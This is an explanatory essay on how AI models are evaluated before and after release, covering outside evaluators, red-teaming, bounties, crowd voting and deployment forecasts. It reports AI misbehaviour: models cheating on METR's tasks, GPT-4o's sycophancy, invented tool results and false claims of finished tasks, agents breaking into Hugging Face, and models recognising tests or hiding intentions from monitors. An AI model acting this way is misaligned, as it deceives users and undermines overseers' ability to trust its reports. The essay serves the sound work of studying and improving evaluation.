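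Some evaluators have begun to work inside the companies. In September 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised them access similar to an employee's, and on 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations. thezvi describes the terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months, looking for signs that models could secretly work against their developers. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, and Transluce has six weeks to examine the company's own alignment tests. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will mainly help OpenAI's researchers.

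Mother Jones objects in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) that OpenAI can often choose which employees the assessors speak to. thezvi welcomes the agreements but thinks they fall well short of Altman's promise, partly because none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices.

### Who pays, and who approves the report

OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, in money or in free use of its models, though some decline. The company says in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that payment never depends on the results. But evaluators that decline payment still need access to the models. NPR quotes a disclosure by METR that its work with unreleased models and its free computing give it an incentive to keep "a cordial relationship with AI companies", though it takes no other payment from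 them.

*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) compares this to Arthur Andersen earning millions in consulting fees from Enron while auditing its accounts. Accenture has a similar potential conflict. Anthropic agreed in September to take in evaluators from the consulting firm, which also works with Anthropic to promote AI tools to businesses. Public funding would avoid some of these problems. For example, SecureBio belongs to a group that has won a three-year contract to help the European Commission monitor chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks from AI.

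Evaluators can't always publish what they find. Under the sample contract terms OpenAI has released, an outsider's results on an unreleased model count as OpenAI's confidential information, and the outsider needs OpenAI's written approval to publish them. OpenAI says it reviews reports for confidentiality and accuracy, but the sample terms don't limit its reasons for refusing approval to those two.

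Some evaluators have negotiated or adopted stricter rules. SecureBio lets developers point out confidential business information but doesn't let them remove unfavourable results. Apollo can explain how any redactions affect its conclusions. METR and Redwood Research each sent a researcher into OpenAI in July and August 2026 and found several weaknesses in the system that monitors its agents, including one that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions. The two groups had less freedom to publish their findings. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary, and the groups couldn't independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

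Evaluators inside a company also depend on staff who are willing to talk. OpenAI dismissed three employees in autumn 2026, and two of them believe they were dismissed for how they communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this and says they broke its rules on sensitive information.

### What a week with GPT-5.5 could establish

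From 2 to 9 April 2026, SecureBio had access to two unreleased versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. OpenAI had switched off the filter that blocks dangerous biology questions, but the model could still refuse to answer them. SecureBio could conclude much more about some questions than about others.

| Question | Test | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| How much does the model know about practical virology? | 322 questions, with no refusals | It scored 52.0%, more than any human specialist who had taken the test |
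| Can it carry out the steps of a protein-design project? | Nine tasks, most of which the model often refused | It did about as well as other leading models on the attempts that it didn't refuse, but there were too few to say much |
| Will the finished product refuse dangerous requests? | 542 dangerous and harmless prompts, with the filter off | Unclear, because the finished product would have a filter |
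| Can a determined user get round the refusals? | About 22 hours of conversation with three biologists, who didn't systematically try jailbreaks | Uncertain, although harmless-sounding explanations sometimes weakened the refusals |

SecureBio could be confident about the model's knowledge because the model answered the questions. Elsewhere, a refusal could mean that the model lacked the ability or was withholding it. Some refusals still provided the requested help. In one case, the model declined to recommend a tool for a dangerous purpose, then named several suitable ones and picked out the best. An evaluator who only counted refusals would have recorded this response as safe.

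The virology score also has a different meaning for somebody who needs correct answers. It is alarming to a biosecurity expert that the model beat the specialists, but a scientist who relied on it in the laboratory should notice that it failed nearly half the questions. (The specialists often answered only some of them, so the comparison is approximate.)

In June, OpenAI gave SecureBio better access to GPT-5.6 Sol, including a "railfree" version without filters or trained refusals. One task was to get round the checks that suppliers run on DNA orders. The version that OpenAI meant to launch refused, so SecureBio could not have learned anything about the underlying ability by testing that version alone. The railfree version usually succeeded, though with a known method that would be inconvenient in practice, according to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*.

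Before OpenAI released Sol to a limited group, outsiders had learned what the model could do. They learned how well the product's safeguards worked only after that release, when SecureBio tested them. The product refused 66% of the high-risk prompts, while the best models refuse more than 90%. OpenAI (2026) points out, in discussing hacking tests, that an evaluation with lowered safeguards doesn't measure how a public product ordinarily behaves.

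Even with good access, evaluators can struggle to decide how to score the results. METR (2026) received Sol's unedited reasoning and a version without guardrails, and found that the model cheated on METR's programming tasks more often than any public model it had tested in the same set-up. When METR counted cheating as failure, as it normally does, it estimated that Sol had a 50% chance of completing tasks that take a person about 11.3 hours, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. Counting the same attempts as successes made the estimate about ten times as long. For the earlier GPT-5.4, removing the successes that came from cheating cut METR's estimate from about 13 hours to 6.

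### The evaluators' own doubts

Several evaluators told NPR that their results may not hold outside the test. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research said it was very difficult to ensure that they would. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, thinks that researchers can't yet evaluate even the simplest AI systems effectively, and that results become less reliable as systems gain tools or work together.

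They still see some value in the work. Mallen thinks there is now fairly strong evidence that current models don't cheat on tasks in pursuit of some long-term goal. Conrad Stosz of Transluce called evaluation results some of the industry's best evidence on safety, though he couldn't say when they become sufficient. Developers have made similar admissions. Six days after releasing Astra, OpenAI added to its system card that observing no failures in the alignment tests doesn't establish reliability across settings.

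Evaluators who use AI in their own work can encounter the same errors they are trying to measure. Researchers from METR and Redwood who investigated how OpenAI's agents had broken into the software company Hugging Face in July 2026 had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents. One of the researchers, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the outputs of the agents doing the analysis were often wrong, overconfident or "missing key details", according to Mother Jones. A police force that uses AI to summarise witness statements should expect some trouble too, since even professional evaluators struggle to get valid summaries of their own evidence.

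The force also can't expect these evaluators to test its summaries. They have little time and spend most of it on dangerous abilities and misbehaviour, where a failure could do the most harm.

### What the rules require

The European Union's AI Act only recommends outside evaluators, but Koivula and Tlaie write that its Code of Practice requires developers to have an independent assessment in some cases. Developers choose whether to sign the code.

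Illinois went further with SB 315, which its governor signed on 6 July 2026. From 1 January 2028, developers of the most advanced models will have to commission independent compliance audits and publish summaries of them if their annual revenue is above $500 million, according to MINT Lab's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). A compliance audit checks whether a company meets its obligations, so a developer could pass one even if its chatbot was bad at summarizing text.

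OpenAI presents its November agreements with the four organisations as part of its commitments under the voluntary White House accord of September 2026, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. But companies can still set the terms of access. In July, NAAIMES (2026) published guidance for outside evaluators written by the government institutes in a ten-member international network, but the guidance doesn't give evaluators a right of access.

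Letting evaluators test a model without showing its developer the test prompts could make access easier to grant. Google and AVERI, an institute that works on AI auditing, tried this in a pilot. Google couldn't see the prompts, so it couldn't train a model on them.

### Flaw reports from anyone

Someone who tests a tool uninvited may have nowhere useful to report a fault, and may have broken the tool's terms of service by looking for one. Longpre and colleagues (2025), in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, propose borrowing the arrangements that software companies use for security flaws.

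They propose that people report flaws on a standard form, with details such as the version of the system, the steps that reproduce the flaw and the harm it could do. Developers would accept reports on a wide range of flaws and promise not to sue or ban researchers who act in good faith and follow agreed rules. A coordinating body would send each report to everyone affected by the flaw, since the same trick or mistake often turns up in several companies' models.

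The form would work better for some faults than others. A researcher can easily describe a prompt that produces instructions for a weapon. An officer would first have to notice that a summary left out a witness's glasses, then attach a confidential statement to prove it. The legal protection would mainly help people who test on purpose, because ordinary users rarely break the rules by asking for a summary. Even so, developers could use a shared record to see faults that are now scattered across complaints to different companies.

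### Red-teaming events

In August 2023, about 2,200 people at DEF CON, a hacker conference in Las Vegas, tried to make eight language models fail. Each session lasted 50 minutes. The organisers set challenges, such as getting a model to give a wrong answer to a sum or to reveal a credit card number it was supposed to keep secret. Judges accepted about 2,700 of more than 17,000 conversations as successful.

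That is roughly 15%. Participants were trying to cause failures, picked their own challenges and could reuse a trick that had worked, so the figure doesn't measure how often those models, now long out of date, failed in ordinary use. The event did show that certain failures were possible and which approaches produced them. Amateurs could contribute because the organisers had told them what to look for, and most people can recognise a wrong sum without an expert's help.

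The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) later tested attacks and ordinary use separately in a pilot called ARIA. Participants tested applications built for three purposes, one of which was to discuss television series without giving away the plot. Some people tried to make the applications break their rules, while others used them much as customers would. Using both kinds of test lets evaluators tell whether a fault appears in ordinary use or only under deliberate attack. Anyone who knows a series can recognize a spoiler, but users of most general-purpose tools have no rule that clear to apply.

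### Bug bounties

In a bug bounty, a company pays people who find faults that qualify under its rules. Bounties tend to attract skilled attackers, who can spend weeks on a problem instead of 50 minutes.

Anthropic tested a filter against universal jailbreaks, each of which works on many different questions. In a private bounty, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more on an early version, and none found a universal jailbreak. In February 2025, Anthropic put a revised version online for anyone to attack. Within a week, four participants had got through all eight levels of the challenge, one of them with a universal jailbreak. The early version was stricter and refused too many harmless questions, so the two results aren't directly comparable. Still, a developer that had stopped after the private bounty might have been too confident about the version it wanted to use.

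If nobody claims a bounty, that is fairly good evidence that the particular attack is hard, provided the reward is large enough and the participants are skilled. But their attempts aren't a sample of ordinary requests, so they can't support a 3/n limit on failures in everyday use. Participants also look for the problems the company pays for. When OpenAI opened its bug bounty in 2023, it paid for security flaws and excluded problems with the content of the model's answers, such as an invented court case.

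### Trial versions

When a developer releases a trial version, people bring their own tasks, so the developer doesn't have to invent them. ChatGPT began in November 2022 as a free "research preview" open to almost anyone. Recent trials of powerful models have often started with far fewer people. According to thezvi's *GPT-5.6*, only users the White House had approved could try that model at first. OpenAI says its approach is to start conservatively and improve the safeguards based on real-world use.

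A small trial with selected organisations can show whether the tool fits into their work and which faults their staff notice. It reveals less about uses outside that work, such as a parent asking about a child's rash. People may also like a tool for the wrong reason, such as flattery, as happened with the GPT-4o update of April 2025.

The participants take on some of the risk too. A police officer who uses a preview for a live case relies on output whose validity the developer is still investigating. A trial on closed cases would avoid this risk, but the officers wouldn't face the same pressures.

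### Crowd voting

Chatbot Arena, a public website, lets anyone type a question and read answers from two unnamed models. The visitor votes for the better answer, and the site turns the votes into ratings. In the usual formula,

chance that A beats B = 1 / (1 + 10^((rating of B − rating of A)/400)).

A model with a 100-point lead should therefore win about 64% of the time. The method needs no answer key and collects questions that no benchmark writer would have thought of. Liu (2025), in *Introducing the 2025 SEAL Models of the Year Awards*, describes a similar system at Scale AI, in which users choose between unnamed models.

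*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) argued that Chatbot Arena favoured a few large companies. Some of these companies could test several private versions of a model and withdraw the scores they didn't like. Meta tested 27 before it released Llama 4. Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the site's data, which can help a developer train a model to do well on the site. In the paper's experiment, a limited amount of extra data raised a model's score on a test drawn from the same source by up to 112%.

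Choosing the best of many scores inflates the result even if nobody trains on the data. Suppose a developer tests 27 equally good versions, and luck typically moves a rating by 10 points. On average, the highest of the 27 ratings will be about 20 points too high. Those 20 points equal winning only 53% of votes instead of 50%, but they can be enough to move a model up a crowded ranking.

LMArena, which runs the site, disputed some of the study's figures and replied that any developer could submit models for testing before release. It said these tests help developers find out which version people prefer. This is a reasonable defence if the developer releases the winning version and new votes replace the old ones. But Meta's highly ranked Llama 4 entry was an experimental version customised for conversation, which the public couldn't download. LMArena said Meta should have made this clearer,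 and LMArena then changed its own rules. It also adjusts ratings for the length and formatting of answers, since these can win votes without making an answer more accurate.

Fairer rules would make the ranking a better measure of what visitors prefer, but not a measure of output validity. A visitor who asks for a summary of a long document will seldom reread the document before voting, so a smooth summary that omits the witness's glasses could easily beat a clumsy one that mentions them.

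### What a crowd can and can't find

The best reason to involve the public is that they use AI tools in more ways, speak more languages and know about more subjects than any team of specialists. In late 2024, Singapore's government invited people from nine Asian countries to look for cultural bias in four language models, in English and in their own languages. A tester in California might read a Thai or Malay answer in translation and miss an insult that local participants would recognise. A court interpreter or a farm vet will also ask questions that wouldn't occur to an AI researcher.

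Suppose a fault affects only people who use a tool in one unusual way, and one user in 2,000 does. A team of 50 testers has about a 2.5% chance of including such a person, while a crowd of 10,000 has a 99.3% chance if its members resemble the tool's users.

Volunteer testers often differ from the people who will use the tool. People who attend a hacker conference or vote on chatbots for fun are probably younger and more interested in technology than the public, and they ask different questions. Even a group of ten thousand hackers may not include a police officer who takes statements in Welsh. A developer can reduce this problem by recruiting people from the missing groups, or by giving more weight to the few members of those groups who took part.

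Recruiting a representative crowd doesn't help if its members can't see the fault. In the example, about five of the 10,000 people would use the tool in the unusual way. If each had a 50% chance of noticing and reporting the fault, the developer would have about a 92% chance of hearing of it. If the fault were a plausible omission that each had only a 2% chance of catching, that would fall to about 10%. Public testing could therefore produce thousands of reports about rude or absurd answers and hardly any about the errors that users are most likely to rely on.

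A police force could get some of the variety by asking officers from every unit to try a chatbot on closed cases. Detectives who know the cases would also need to check a random sample of the outputs that nobody complained about, to find the faults those officers missed.

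## Comparing test results with behaviour after release

In April 2025, OpenAI tested an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, on a small number of users, who liked it. Four days after the wider release began, the company began withdrawing the update because it flattered people and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains what the company had tested and why it released the update.

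### The GPT-4o update

The update combined several changes, including a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI now believes that together they weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear).

OpenAI's offline tests covered mathematics, coding, chat and personality, and the results were generally good. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users. None of the release tests tracked sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time. In the small user trial, OpenAI looked at ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use, which all seemed to favour the update.

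Some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off. They were more worried about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back an update with good test results because a few people were uneasy about it. It released the update and later said this was "the wrong call".

The user trial correctly predicted that people would like the new model. But OpenAI had used thumbs-up ratings both to help train the model and to judge it, so the trial was poorly suited to detecting whether the model had learned to please. The testers' unease was more independent evidence, but it's hard to know how much weight to give such feelings in general because OpenAI didn't say in its account how often testers had felt the same about updates that turned out fine.

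OpenAI completed the release on Friday 25 April and monitored it over the weekend. By Sunday the problem was clear, and that night the company changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours. By then, users had found alarming examples. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* describes one from Bloomberg, in which a user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations celebrating hunger, and ChatGPT wrote them.

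*Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) quotes OpenAI's first explanation, which was that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. A thumbs-up records how somebody felt about one reply, so it can't show whether a month of such replies helped them. The tests had also not kept up with how people used ChatGPT. OpenAI said that people had begun asking it for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier, and that this hadn't been a primary focus of its work.

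OpenAI promised to let problems with hallucination, deception, reliability and personality block a launch, even when the only evidence was testers' judgement. It also added tests for sycophancy, planned early trials with volunteers for some updates, and said it would publish known limitations with both small and large updates. In 2026 it held back GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because the model described its own work poorly, which is consistent with the first promise. The new tests should help catch sycophancy in future, but a fault that nobody has written a test for could still go unnoticed before release.

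### Forecasts from real conversations

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI has since tried to predict how often a new model will misbehave in ordinary use. The researchers take recent conversations between users and an existing model, with identifying details removed. They cut each conversation off after a user message and have the new model write the next reply. A model grader checks these replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and the rate of each kind becomes the forecast. After release, the researchers run the same grader on real conversations with the new model and compare the rates.

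The table shows some of the results for GPT-5.4, which was checked on about 700,000 conversations from March 2026. The figures are rates per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | Observed with the previous model, GPT-5.2 | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Observed with GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstates or invents the results of a tool, such as a search | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Claims to have finished a task when it hasn't | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 |
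| Asks for needless confirmation instead of doing the task | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Presents uncertain or incomplete information as certain or complete | 244.0 | 339.0 | 246.8 |
| States something as true that its own reasoning indicated was untrue | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Uses the browser as a calculator while appearing to search | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The forecast in the first row is impressive because it correctly predicted that the rate would triple. The last two forecasts are poor. Both predicted a rate well below the old model's, but the new model's actual rate was higher than the old model's. The forecast for the calculator trick was too low by a factor of 21.

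Errors that large were unusual. According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the median error across several GPT-5 releases was a factor of 1.5, so a true rate of 15 in 100,000 might be predicted as 10 in 100,000. Williams and colleagues attribute most of the largest errors to differences between the simulation and the real product, especially in how each generated replies. They estimate that with a perfectly realistic simulation, the largest error for GPT-5.4 would have been a factor of about 2.5. If so, better engineering could remove much of the error.

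### Simpler forecasts as a comparison

A forecasting method is useful only if it is more accurate than methods that take less work. OpenAI's usual method tests models on difficult prompts taken from conversations in which earlier models misbehaved. Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with this method on nine kinds of banned content over three releases. When the rate of one kind of content rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases and the difficult prompts in 7. With smaller changes included, the simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and the difficult prompts in 16.

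The simulation did less well against the simplest forecast, that the new model will misbehave exactly as often as the old one. For GPT-5.4, the simulation's predictions were closer to the actual rates in 11 of 20 categories but no better overall. The researchers point out that its predictions were closer in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. But this comparison favours the simulation, because it includes only categories where a forecast of no change was wrong by at least that much. A developer also can't identify those categories before the release.

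The researchers registered their first forecasts on 6 March, before GPT-5.4 came out. They then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, a day before anyone on the team looked at the results. The table shows these later forecasts, which the team made after release but without having seen the results. The original forecasts did somewhat better than the difficult prompts, but chance would produce a lead that big about 13% of the time. For the later forecasts, the figure was about 5% after the team corrected a mistake in the comparison.

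### What the forecasts leave out

None of the 20 categories covers wrong answers in general. A false statement counts as a fabrication only if the model's written reasoning indicated that it was false. If a chatbot overlooks the witness's missing glasses and leaves them out of a summary, the grader records nothing. OpenAI says developers could use the method to predict any property of a model's replies, but to predict omissions, they would first need a grader that can find them.

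The same grader produces the forecast and the observed rate. If it misses half of all invented search results both before and after release, the forecast will look perfect even though both rates are half the true rate.

The conversations are only part of ChatGPT's traffic, because Williams and colleagues left out business accounts, temporary chats, conversations with attached files, and users who don't let OpenAI use their data to improve models. A police force that uploads statements through a business account would fall into two of the excluded groups.

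Rare failures are out of reach too. OpenAI doesn't expect the method to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages.

Outside researchers don't have OpenAI's records, so the team also tried WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 with OpenAI's records to 2.44 with WildChat. The WildChat forecasts correctly showed which of two models behaved better 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. These forecasts are weak evidence about a particular model, but outsiders can use them to compare models from different companies without anyone's permission.

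### Scoring developers on their predictions

A regulator could require developers to make predictions and hold them to the results. Chan, in *Evaluating Predictions of Model Behaviour*, a 2024 article for the Centre for the Governance of AI, describes how this might work:

1. The developer submits a model and its test results for approval.
2. The regulator writes new tests of the same kind of task, with more varied inputs.
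3. The developer reads a detailed description of the new tests but can't run them.
4. For each test, the developer predicts whether the model will succeed.
5. The regulator compares the predictions with the actual results.

If the developer's predictions are little better than chance, it probably doesn't understand how its test results carry over to new situations. The regulator could then ask for more tests, require closer monitoring or block the release.

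Chan puts chance accuracy on yes/no questions at about 50%, but that baseline works only if the model succeeds about half the time. If the model passes 90 of 100 tests, a developer who answers "yes" every time will score 90% without understanding anything. To avoid this problem, the regulator could follow Chan's other suggestion and put the same questions to a group that knows only basic facts, such as the model's size, then measure how much better the developer scores. In OpenAI's study, the forecast of no change served as the baseline, and it was hard to beat.

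Chan is unsure whether the scheme would be worth the trouble. A developer that doubts its test results could run more tests without predicting anything. There may also be nobody who can predict results well, in which case the scores wouldn't separate careful developers from careless ones. And if the regulator punished developers mainly for underestimating what their models can do, they would learn to overestimate. Chan suggests scoring the reasoning behind a prediction as well as the prediction.

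The proposal also uses more tests in place of real use. OpenAI compared its forecasts with real use, but it chose the categories, built the grader and assessed the results itself. A regulator could combine the two approaches by collecting forecasts before a release and having an independent reviewer check them against real use a few weeks later.

### When a model can recognise a test

All these predictions assume that a model behaves the same way in use as in testing. If it detects tests and behaves more cautiously in them, 3,000 tests without a failure bound its failure rate only for conversations it classifies as tests. More tests of the same kind wouldn't help, because the model would detect those too.

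Evaluation awareness matters more for some faults than for others. A model that can't read a witness's handwriting will fail both in a test and after release. But a model that skips a page might report this only if it predicts that somebody will check.

Williams and colleagues showed GPT-5.2 records of its own work and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. It labelled at least 98.9% of the records from conventional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones. The low rate for simulated conversations is a good reason to build tests from real conversations.

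This shows what the model can do when asked. It doesn't show that the model was thinking about tests while it worked, or that it behaved differently. In alignment tests, GPT-5.2's reasoning mentioned that it might be under evaluation in between 1.2% and 26.8% of cases, depending on the group of tests, and this didn't always affect its behaviour. Many of the clues were obvious, such as exam-style questions, so testers could remove some of them. GPT-5.2 dates from December 2025, and the rates for newer models may be quite different.

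### Harm before release

In 2026, some tests caused harm outside the companies that ran them. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reports that OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during safety testing. After incidents of its own, Anthropic strengthened its test environments and temporarily stopped many evaluations that gave models internet access, according to Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, wrote on X that public release is "no longer the important barrier for harm". Some evaluators therefore want outside testing to begin while a model is still in training.

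### The case for releasing in stages

Because tests before release miss so much, a developer can release a tool to a few people, watch what happens and then expand access. Real users bring tasks that nobody thought to test, and they continue the conversation after the first reply. Kumari notes in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* that a model may respond well at first and then give harmful information after the user has gradually changed the context. OpenAI's simulation only partly covers this, because it can start in the middle of a long conversation, but the old model wrote the earlier replies and the user never answers the new one.

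Lessons from behaviour after release can also improve later tests. Weidinger and colleagues give an example from medicine, where reports to a US database showed that some medical devices failed more often for patients of certain races. The findings informed new guidelines on who should take part in trials before approval.

The objection to relying on release to find problems is that members of the public become test subjects, often without knowing it, and that some harm is permanent. OpenAI could restore the old GPT-4o in a day, but it couldn't undo what people had already done on the new version's advice. A developer that publishes a model for anyone to download can't recall it.

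Defenders of staged release reply that developers can limit access, decide beforehand what would make them stop, and keep the old version ready. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google already limit their strongest cybersecurity tools to vetted organisations. Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra* points out that such limits leave ordinary business customers with less capability than the developers know their models have.

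A small release also provides less information. Suppose a tool handles ten million conversations a day and has a serious fault in one of every 10,000. In three days, a full release would produce 3,000 faulty conversations, and a release to 1% of users would produce 30. But if users report only 2% of the faults, the developer would get about 60 reports from the full release and would have a 55% chance of getting none from the small one. To make the small release worthwhile, the developer has to look for faults itself instead of waiting for complaints.

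The GPT-4o update also passed a small trial, so a rule such as "stop if users dislike it" would not have stopped its release. A stopping rule has to be based on a measure of the harm it is meant to prevent, which is difficult when nobody has thought of that harm yet. OpenAI's promise to act on its testers' vague doubts may therefore prove more useful than another metric.

### Criteria for release

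More than 100 AI researchers, developers and officials contributed to guidance on AI agents (tools that carry out tasks on their own) after a meeting in Singapore in May 2026. They recommend setting criteria for releasing, updating and withdrawing agents, with stricter criteria for agents that act more independently, work in more sensitive fields or can do more kinds of task. The organisation that uses an agent should decide how much freedom to give it and when to expand or reduce that freedom. Outside evaluators should check the agent in realistic settings, and its approval should remain open to review while it is in use.

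The guidance sets no numerical thresholds and states that few technical practices for testing and releasing agents are well established. Still, it is consistent with the earlier conclusion that a police force should approve each use separately.

After trials in which nobody acts on the results, the force could let one unit use the tool for witness summaries. Officers might then compare 300 randomly chosen summaries with the original statements and halt the tool's use at the first serious omission. A tool that makes such an omission in 1% of summaries would have only a 5% chance of passing. But a tool that makes one in every 1,000 summaries would still fail 26% of the time, so the force might halt a tool that is better than its own officers. Before choosing this stopping rule, it should measure how often officers leave out the same kinds of fact.

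### What monitoring misses

OpenAI found the flattery in GPT-4o within days because users could see it in the responses and complained. Like case records, monitoring that relies on complaints seldom catches omissions that the reader can't see.

Some consequences never appear in the developer's records. If a police force uses a chatbot to rank reports about children, the log records the ranking but not what happened to the child at the bottom of the list. Only the force could connect the two, perhaps months later.

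Another weakness of monitoring for dishonesty is that graders often rely on the model's written reasoning to distinguish lies from honest mistakes. Williams and colleagues warn that future models may reason less legibly or learn to hide their intentions, in which case the rate of detected dishonesty could fall only because detection had got worse.

A change in the rates can also be hard to explain. In OpenAI's study, the rate for the typical category varied more during a single model's life than between models. Users' requests change from week to week, and OpenAI sometimes changes a model's standing instructions while it is in use. A developer that sees a sudden rise in invented search results therefore has to work out whether the model, the instructions or the users' requests caused it. Running the current model again on a fixed set of old conversations would help, because the requests would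 stay the same.

### Why an update reopens the question

Evidence about one version may not apply to the next. When OpenAI replaced GPT-5.2 with GPT-5.4, needless requests for confirmation fell by more than half, but misstated tool results tripled. A force that had tested GPT-5.2 and found it reliable enough for searching records would have had good reason to test GPT-5.4 too.

Evaluators may test a different version from the one the public gets. thezvi reports that METR's study of how much Anthropic's models speed up AI research used an early version of the model behind Mythos 5.2, and that this early version was better at such work than the released one. The test therefore probably didn't understate the risk, but buyers have less evidence of how well the released version works.

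Small changes matter too. OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in less than a year, and it didn't announce the April update in advance because it expected the changes to be fairly subtle. Testing the components of that update separately had not revealed their combined effect. An agent that remembers earlier sessions can change even without an update, because the information it has stored affects what it does next.

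A police force can keep a private set of statements to reuse each time the model changes. It can run the old and new versions on all of them and have officers read the summaries that differ in substance. This is practical only if the supplier announces changes and keeps the old version available for a few weeks. If the supplier can change the model without notice, the force has to repeat the test on a schedule, and some officers will use the new version before anyone has checked it.
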